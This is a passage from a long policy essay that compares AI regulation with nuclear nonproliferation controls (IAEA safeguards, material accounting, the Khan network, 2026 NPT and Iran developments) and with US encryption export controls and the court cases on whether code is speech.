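A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has done so, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is a good record, though a government that wants a bomb can also stay outside the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did.

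### How inspectors check

Under IAEA safeguards, a government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where, describes the design of each plant, and reports every later change. Plant operators weigh the material and analyse samples. Inspectors then repeat a random selection of these measurements and can use radiation detectors to examine a container without opening it.

Inspectors cannot measure everything again on each visit, so they put seals on containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody has touched the container, they can rely on the earlier measurement. On their next visit they compare the operator's books with the government's reports and with what they find in the plant. The agency then reports whether it can conclude that all the declared material is still in peaceful use. If it cannot, its board may refer the country to the UN Security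 Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in one year, an average of about ten days per facility. The agency drew conclusions about 179 states.

To decide how much missing material matters, the agency uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) gives it as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235. The uranium figure applies to the uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. A skilled designer needs less, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Kamel doubts that anyone could set such a quantity for AI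 while algorithms keep improving.

### The limits of counting

Inspectors check a plant's accounts much as a shopkeeper checks stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with 1,060. The material unaccounted for is 1,000 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 1,060 = 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs. Somebody may have stolen it, but some of it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

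Japan designed its Rokkasho plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, to handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that volume, a measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. A shortfall of 40 kilograms would therefore not prove that any plutonium had been removed.

The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If 80 kilograms is the standard error, an honest plant's balance will be within 80 kilograms of zero about two-thirds of the time. Inspectors who want a 95 per cent chance of catching a theft, and will accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, can count on noticing only a loss of about

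3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 264 kg

which is 33 significant quantities.

Balancing the plutonium accounts every month lets inspectors detect smaller losses. Each balance then covers about 667 kilograms, with an error of 6.7 kilograms, and inspectors can reliably notice a loss of about 22 kilograms. This is still enough for nearly three bombs, and the agency's goal is to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month. A thief could also take slightly less than the detectable amount each time. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, but errors from a badly calibrated scale add up because they are in the same direction every month.

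Inspectors measure plutonium more carefully than almost anything else, but to control it they also need seals, cameras and a good understanding of how the plant works.

### Hidden plants and private sellers

Nuclear material accounts cover only what a government declares. Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared material during the 1980s. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly inside a research complex that inspectors visited. One of its methods used giant magnets, as the United States had at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, and Iraqi scientists could read about it in published American reports. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

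The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that sign it to report more of their activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces to check for traces of undeclared nuclear work. An expert in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non proliferation treaty* credits the protocol with making inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran much more effective. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

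Export controls also had a gap. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company helping to develop centrifuges. He took designs home and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. He and his partners later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, ordering parts from workshops in several countries so that few suppliers saw the whole plan. The network had been selling for more than a decade when American and European officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia to Libya in October 2003.

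### Governments that gave up

Minval finds that countries abandoned nuclear weapons for several different reasons. South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons programmes and stopped under American pressure. The United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to withdraw military support, which neither could have found elsewhere. Taiwan later resumed some of the work while under IAEA inspection. The United States made it stop again in 1988, after a senior nuclear engineer who had been spying for the CIA defected.

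The treaty was still relevant in these cases. South Korea ratified it in 1975, while the United States and Canada were pressing it to do so. Washington could then hold its ally to a public promise, and inspections made breaking that promise riskier.

Minval mainly cites cost to explain why Sweden and Switzerland did not build nuclear weapons. Swedish commanders realised that a bomb would use up money they wanted for aircraft and ships. Going without one was also easier while the United States seemed likely to help if the Soviet Union attacked. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told DW (2026) that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland had shifted drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. The alliance's nuclear powers now protect them both.

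Argentina and Brazil had each built enrichment plants, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After their military governments fell, the new civilian leaders preferred cooperation, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors visit both countries' plants. Argentina joined the NPT, the treaty it had once mocked, in 1995, and Brazil joined in 1998. The inspections helped both governments show that they had changed course, but both countries had already become democracies when the inspections began.

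South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six warheads outside the NPT, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the treaty in 1991. Controls had not prevented it from making the weapons, but they later allowed inspectors to examine its production records and check that it had declared all its nuclear material.

Libya had been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975 when it bought equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. It gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, after long pressure from Britain and the United States and two months after the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Like Iraq before the Gulf War, Libya had found centrifuges easier to buy than to make work, and many of them were still in boxes.

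Minval adds that Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. That seems right about Syria, whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007, but it is misleading about Iraq, which put much more effort into secret enrichment after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

### Governments that went ahead

India took the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Israel made its plutonium in a reactor built with French help. Pakistan used Khan's centrifuges and continued despite American sanctions, which the United States relaxed when it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

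North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but inspectors took samples and found that it must have done so several times. Their discovery did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. After a decade of disputes, deals and threats, it left the treaty in 2003, and it first tested a bomb in 2006.

From these four cases, Minval concludes that the controls were almost powerless against governments determined to have the bomb and able to withstand outside pressure. That is plausible but close to circular if the only evidence of their determination is that they succeeded. The evidence for Pakistan is better. In 1965, long before Pakistan had a weapons programme, the country's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get one of their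 own.

### What statistics can add

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on the spread of nuclear weapons by comparing many countries over many years. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a table by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu that covers 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. The studies disagree, and the article discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all.

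Comparing the treaty's members with outsiders can overstate its effect, because countries with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to join. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 80 don't want nuclear weapons and 20 do. All 80 join the treaty, along with ten of the 20. The treaty has no effect, and half of the interested countries build a bomb whether they have joined or not. Five of the 90 members therefore build one, or about 6 per cent, compared with five of the ten outsiders, or 50 per cent. The treaty appears to make a country nine times less likely to build a bomb, even though it had no effect.

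Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in their 2016 study. They used each government's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to accept such commitments, then compared members with non-members of similar willingness. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The CSIS article on the arguments for the treaty reports two explanations from their work. Inspections make cheating riskier by giving governments better information about one another, and joining the treaty changes domestic politics.

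This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government's record on other treaties may not reflect how much it wants a bomb. The comparison group is also very small, because nearly every country has joined.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, studied American pressure instead. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, he observed that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. He attributes the decline to a 1976 American policy that made economic and military support conditional on giving up the bomb.

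*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the poor record of imposed sanctions understates their effect, because governments deterred by the threat are never sanctioned. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to start a nuclear weapons programme, and the threat of sanctions deters the 15 that depend on American aid and trade. The other five go ahead, are sanctioned and finish their bombs. The sanctions that the United States imposed would have failed in all five cases, although the policy prevented 15 programmes.

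Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), tests the effect of US sanctions policy against the historical record. Miller finds that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the policy was in place, and that this explains much of the decline in such attempts over time. Sanctions could also stop an existing programme if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Reviewers of his later book for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, found his evidence about sanctions convincing.

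His theory fits the newest nuclear powers reasonably well. India, Israel and Pakistan started their weapons programs before 1976, and North Korea did not depend on the United States. It also fits the treaty members that tried to cheat, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea had little American support to lose.

Still, countries that depend on the United States tend to be those it has promised to defend. They may go without a bomb because they feel safe rather than because they fear sanctions, and the two motives are hard to separate statistically. The NPT came into force in 1970, the suppliers began to coordinate their exports in the mid-1970s, and the sanctions policy followed soon after. A decline in new programmes after 1980 could be due to any or all of these.

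### The controls in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. Trump's administration wanted an agreement that included China.

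When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026 (*World nuclear forces*, 2026). China's arsenal grew from 600 warheads to as many as 620.

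The NPT is under strain too. Its members usually meet every five years to review how well it is working, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed statement. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, say that an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed on much but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The failure changes no one's obligations, but it gives the other members another reason to think that the five are not keeping their side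 of the bargain.

Iran is the more serious case. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors were visiting its facilities almost daily. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States joined later that month, and the two countries started a second war with Iran in February 2026. Since the first attacks, Iran has kept inspectors out of almost all its important sites except the Bushehr power station. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors still do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025 and which they were due to visit the following day.

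In November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iranian highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any material. Libnanews points out that this does not prove Iran did so, and Iran denies wanting a bomb.

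The bombing damaged Iran's plants, but it also caused other countries to lose most of what they knew about its uranium. Other governments may conclude that letting inspectors in is dangerous if enemies can use the inspectors' findings to justify an attack. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Two months later, a senior member of Iran's parliament told reporters that bills to leave the NPT were ready if the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran would be the second country to leave the treaty.

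### Spread and use

The small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear war are different achievements, and the second owes more to luck. The near misses of the Cuban missile crisis involved the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, so a treaty against further spread would not have prevented them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

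Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack may suggest that the risk is tiny, but the arithmetic is less comforting. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

which is not far from a coin toss. At 2 per cent a year it would still be about one in five. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it cannot tell a safe system from one that has been fairly lucky.

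The limited spread of nuclear weapons probably reduces the risk of nuclear war, since fewer governments can make a fatal mistake. But the nine nuclear states could still start one at any time. A policy that kept the most dangerous AI models in a few hands would leave a similar problem, because it would not make those few any more careful.

### Evidence that could decide it

The records of governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it would help explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. If ministers gave up the idea before the United States threatened them or before they signed any agreement, cost or a lack of interest is a better explanation. If they gave it up because they expected inspectors to catch them, the IAEA mattered more than Miller's theory implies. Many of these records are still secret, and ministers do not always write down their real reasons.

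Changes in American policy may provide a better test of whether the NPT or American power has done more to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppose South Korea lost confidence in American protection and no longer feared American sanctions, while the NPT and its inspections continued as before. South Korea has the money and engineers to build a bomb, and polls there regularly find majority support for having one. If it started a weapons programme, that would suggest American power had been the main restraint. In that case, an IAEA for AI would achieve little unless a powerful country was willing to back it. If South Korea went without a bomb for another 20 years, the treaty would look much more effective.

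## Cryptography: can a law restrict mathematics?

Nuclear controls depend on fissile material being hard to make. Encryption requires no scarce material, so anyone with a computer and a published method can use it. The US government still tried to control it from the 1970s until 2000. That attempt is the best historical test of Ben Horowitz's complaint that regulating AI means outlawing mathematics.

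Encryption turns a message into gibberish that only someone with the right key can turn back. The method is usually public, so the secrecy depends on the key, a string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, which for a key of *n* bits takes

time = 2ⁿ ÷ guesses per second

At a billion guesses a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about 18 minutes, while trying every 128-bit key takes about 10²² years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. Each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work but adds almost no work for the user.

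### Warnings to researchers

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that someone else is tapping. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, worried that such work would make their job much harder.

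In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that members who published research on cryptography, or discussed it at international meetings, might be breaking arms export law. He wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied having asked him to. Stanford's lawyers were more confident of defending a professor than a student, so Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself that October. At MIT, the three inventors of RSA encryption stopped mailing copies of their paper for some months and then resumed. The government did not prosecute anyone.

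Officials had a firmer power over patent applications, which they could place under secrecy orders. In April 1978 they imposed orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. The inventors complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. Secrecy orders only affect people who apply for a patent, so they could not have stopped researchers who published without applying for one.

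The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 an academic study group recommended that researchers send their papers to the agency before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. Some researchers submitted papers, and the agency asked for few changes. In 1940 Szilard had persuaded some physicists to withhold their findings because they feared a German bomb. Most cryptographers had no comparable fear, and many thought the public needed better encryption.

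### Weak keys for foreigners

The government had more success with companies. American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Under a 1992 arrangement with software publishers, officials quickly approved mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Americans could use keys of any length within the United States.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1996, Lotus found a compromise for the international edition of its Notes email program. That edition used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key to the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. At a billion guesses a second, the NSA could try every combination of the remaining 40 bits in 18 minutes, while anyone else would need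 585 years to try every 64-bit key.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke the 40-bit encryption of one Netscape message in eight days, using about 120 otherwise idle workstations.

### PGP

Individuals were harder to control than companies. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with strong keys. Somebody posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Customs officials began investigating in 1993 whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining the decision.

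By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. The export rules covered code on a disk but generally exempted code on paper. In 1997 PGP's supporters sent printed copies of a newer version to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the working program from the scans. Regulators had anticipated this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but they did not stop the books.

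### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would give telephones strong encryption and still let the police listen. It used 80-bit keys, and its encryption method was secret. Every chip had its own permanent key, and the government would split a copy of that key between two agencies. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. An investigator with a warrant could collect both halves of the permanent key, use them to recover the call's key from the block, and decrypt the call.

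To stop people from removing the block, the receiving chip would not work unless the block contained a valid 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could get round this by generating random blocks until one passed, because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The two users could then communicate with strong encryption, and the police could not use the block to decrypt their messages. With the equipment Blaze tested, finding a block that passed took about 42 minutes on average, which was too long for most phone calls but acceptable for email.

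The chip would probably have failed even without Blaze's findings. Using it was voluntary, few people outside the government bought it, and foreigners had little reason to want a phone whose keys the U.S. government held. The administration had largely given up on it by 1996.

### The government gives way

In late 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products that let the authorities recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

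In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single government review. People who published source code free of charge had only to tell the government where to find it. American software companies had lobbied hard for the change, arguing correctly that foreign customers who could not buy strong encryption from them could buy it from somebody else. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

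### Is code speech?

Two professors sued while companies lobbied. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his academic paper about it, or even his instructions in English. EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* notes that the rules also required him to register as an arms dealer.

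In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the First Amendment, because cryptographers explain ideas with it much as economists do with graphs. The government had argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. The majority replied that people still read and learn from source code, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it.

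The judges objected to how the licensing scheme worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They normally had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The Ninth Circuit stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expression. It also distinguished between controlling encryption products and blocking scientific ideas, which are central to what the First Amendment protects. A scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge might have survived.

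The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules before that panel ruled. Campaigners still cite *Bernstein* as establishing that code is speech, although the opinion is not binding on any court.

The second professor, Peter Junger, taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, code included, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained the restricted software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for several midwestern states, held that the First Amendment protects source code, a ruling that still stands.

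The ruling still allowed the government to regulate source code. The judges said that national security can outweigh the right to publish code if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. They did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had just changed. As in the *Progressive* case about the hydrogen bomb, the government avoided a final ruling because circumstances changed.

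### An order against posting code

A year later, another appeals court upheld a ban on publishing a program. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed DVD player, and wrote a program called DeCSS that removed the protection. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put the program on his website with an article about it. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that forbids distributing tools for breaking such protection.

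In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, even when it consists only of ones and zeros. But the judges upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. They reasoned that a recipe does nothing until a cook reads and understands it, whereas a computer can run a program at the click of a mouse. The law applied to DeCSS because of what the program did, and would have applied even if nobody could learn anything from reading it. The judges compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would remain valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

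The case counts against the view that calling something code or mathematics puts it beyond the law. It also shows how little an order against one publisher can achieve, since this one restrained Corley but had little effect on anyone else who wanted to copy a film. Hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the end of 1999, and the trial judge acknowledged that it was still widely available when he issued the order. In 2001 the mathematician Phil Carmody found a prime number whose digits, in the right notation, were a compressed copy of the program.

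### Code that nobody owns

The most recent of these cases, which concerned Tornado Cash, was not decided on free-speech grounds. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network, that hides where money came from. A user pays a fixed amount into a pool, receives a password and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a different account. If thousands of people use the pool, observers cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Some users had good reasons to want this privacy. One man, for example, had donated to Ukraine and feared Russian hackers. North Korean hackers also used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money.

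In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to change its pool programs, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove the programs. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury relied on a statute that lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own or control them.

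The Treasury's other arguments failed too. As Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) explains, the court found that the programs were not contracts, because there was nobody on the other side, and were not services, because no human effort went into running them. The law firm calls the ruling's formal effect narrow because it is binding only in the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) and does not protect programs that somebody can still change.

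The judges were interpreting one statute from the 1970s and suggested that Congress might want to update it. Their decision also left the government largely free to prosecute people, as Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions* points out. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. A government can therefore punish the author of a program even when it cannot switch the program off.

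### The bill for weak keys

The export rules also caused harm long after the government relaxed them. A browser and a website begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method. In the 1990s, programmers included weak "export-grade" methods so that American websites could communicate with foreign browsers, and many never removed them.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wireless connection, could change a browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export-grade kind. The website would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. An RSA key of that length is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can break it by factoring a large number into its two primes instead of trying every key. This took about seven hours on rented computers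 and cost around $100. In a scan, 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply the weak keys.

Two months later, another team described Logjam, a similar attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. The team found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites with secure connections still accepted its export-grade version, which relied on a 512-bit prime number. Most of these sites used the same prime. After a week of preparatory calculation for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites shared the prime, the attack worked against

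0.084 × 0.82 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 per cent of the top million sites.

These figures measure how many sites were open to attack, and nobody knows how many criminals or spies exploited the weakness. Software makers share the blame, since they had fifteen years to delete the old methods. But the weakness existed only because of the export rules, and it also affected Americans, whom the rules had never required to use weak keys.

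### What the controls bought

For most of the 1990s, the controls did keep the encryption in the standard foreign versions of popular American programs weak enough for a well-equipped intelligence agency to break. Most users never change their software's default settings, and few would have known what key length meant. Some American companies also sold the weak version at home to avoid maintaining two versions.

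The people the government most wanted to overhear could get stronger encryption. A drug trafficker in 1996 could download PGP or buy a strong product made abroad. A programmer in Australia released a free patch that gave the export version of Netscape's browser full-strength encryption. The controls therefore worked best against people who were not trying to hide, though intelligence agencies learn a good deal from such people, including careless officials and criminals.

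The controls partly succeeded in delaying strong encryption. The method Diffie and Hellman published in 1976 could have protected ordinary computer users by the early 1990s, but strong encryption did not become normal in exported software until about 2000. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because computers were slow and most people had nothing to buy online. The government also wanted a general way to read strongly encrypted messages, which it never obtained.

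### Turnbull, Australia and Apple

Governments have since turned from limiting encryption to demanding access to the data it protects. In July 2017 a journalist asked Malcolm Turnbull, the Australian prime minister, whether the laws of mathematics would defeat his plan to make technology companies help the police read encrypted messages. Turnbull called those laws "very commendable" but said that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia".

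Cryptographers laughed at him, but he was half right. An Australian law can require a company to change its product or hand over a key. It cannot make a deliberate weakness work only for the police, because the mathematics works the same way for anyone who uses it. A company can guard a spare key carefully, but that key would be very valuable to a thief.

The Act that Australia passed in December 2018 reflects both points. Officials can ask a company for help, order it to use abilities it already has, or order it to build new ones. But they may not make it introduce a "systemic weakness" into its encryption. Critics called the definition vague. In the law's early years, agencies relied almost entirely on voluntary requests, so the limit has had little testing.

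Britain has gone further with Apple. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly gave the company a technical capability notice, an order to build or maintain a way to provide customers' data when officials have a warrant. The notice's targets included Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts photos, backups and other files in iCloud so that even Apple cannot read them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reported, citing a tribunal document, that the order covered iCloud users worldwide. The document relied on facts the tribunal had assumed for the sake of argument, because the government would not confirm that the order existed. The notice would not have allowed mass surveillance, since officials would still have needed warrants for particular people, groups or investigations.

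Apple refused to build the access and instead stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain in February 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, Apple holds the keys to the affected data of customers without the setting and can respond to valid legal requests for it. The Home Office thus got much of what it wanted from British users without making Apple write new code. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted, so only the people communicating have the keys.

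American politicians objected that the order threatened the privacy of US citizens, and President Trump compared it to something China might do. Britain then replaced the worldwide order with one limited to British users. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that Apple's first legal challenge ended in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Pressure from an ally had limited the British demand before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

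Apple has since challenged the narrower order, according to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* (August 2026). The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, then rejected the government's argument that admitting the notice existed would damage national security. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the tribunal confirming that the Home Office had issued one. The order remains in force. A final hearing is expected in 2027 in a case that the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International have brought against the power to issue such orders, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

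Apple gave way on the British setting because it has a business and customers in Britain. A Briton who wants stronger protection can still encrypt files with a free program before uploading them. Like the old American export rules, the British order therefore changes the protection millions of people get by default but does not stop a determined person from using stronger encryption.

### Verdicts on the mathematics claim

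Law cannot restrict mathematics in the sense that it cannot change a theorem. No statute can make a 128-bit key easier to guess. This limit matters more for encryption than for AI policy, because some of what governments ask for is impossible, such as encryption that is weak only against honest investigators. This limit does not stop a government from banning a product, licensing a seller or demanding a key.

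The claim that governments have no *right* to restrict mathematics is partly true in the United States. Judges have treated source code as protected speech, so a law that required researchers to get permission before publishing methods for training AI would face a serious constitutional challenge. But *Junger* allows restrictions justified by national security, and *Corley* allows a court to forbid publication of a program because of what it does. Courts in other countries may rule differently.

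Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program did, because he could explain an idea to colleagues by showing them his source code. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, although researchers do study weights and publish some for others to study. The law is not settled, but a judge who followed *Corley* could accept that weights convey information and still let the government restrict a model that helps people make weapons.

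As a claim about enforcement, the slogan is only partly right. The American government could not stop Zimmermann's users from copying a small program and running it at home, but for years it persuaded or compelled Netscape and other large companies to sell weaker encryption than they could have made. Horowitz's general claim is therefore false, but it is true that a law cannot reliably stop people from doing calculations that they can do cheaply and privately on equipment they already own.

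### Where AI differs

Encryption fits that narrower claim almost perfectly. An ordinary phone can encrypt a one-megabyte photo in about a hundredth of a second. Training the model with 100 billion weights from the earlier example takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. A phone that managed a trillion a second would need

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹² = 6 × 10¹² seconds

or about 190,000 years. A developer needs a building full of chips instead, and a government can find the building, license its owner or limit its electricity.

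The economics are different too. The export rules restricted key length, but a user could move from a 40-bit key to a 128-bit key at almost no expense. More AI training usually requires more money, chips and time. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore restrict something already expensive, which makes it easier to enforce.

This advantage applies to training, and much less once a model has been trained. People who have downloaded the weights of a model small enough to run at home are in much the same position as PGP's users. Larger models still need costly machines, but a criminal group could rent or buy them. The history of cryptography suggests that a government should act before the weights are public.

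Weak keys also show that restrictions can have side effects. If hospitals and banks could not use the best AI models to find flaws in their software, criminals with stolen models might find the flaws first. A limit on training could leave existing flaws unrepaired for longer, though it would not itself create flaws in other people's systems the way export-grade encryption did.

### Rulings and records to watch for

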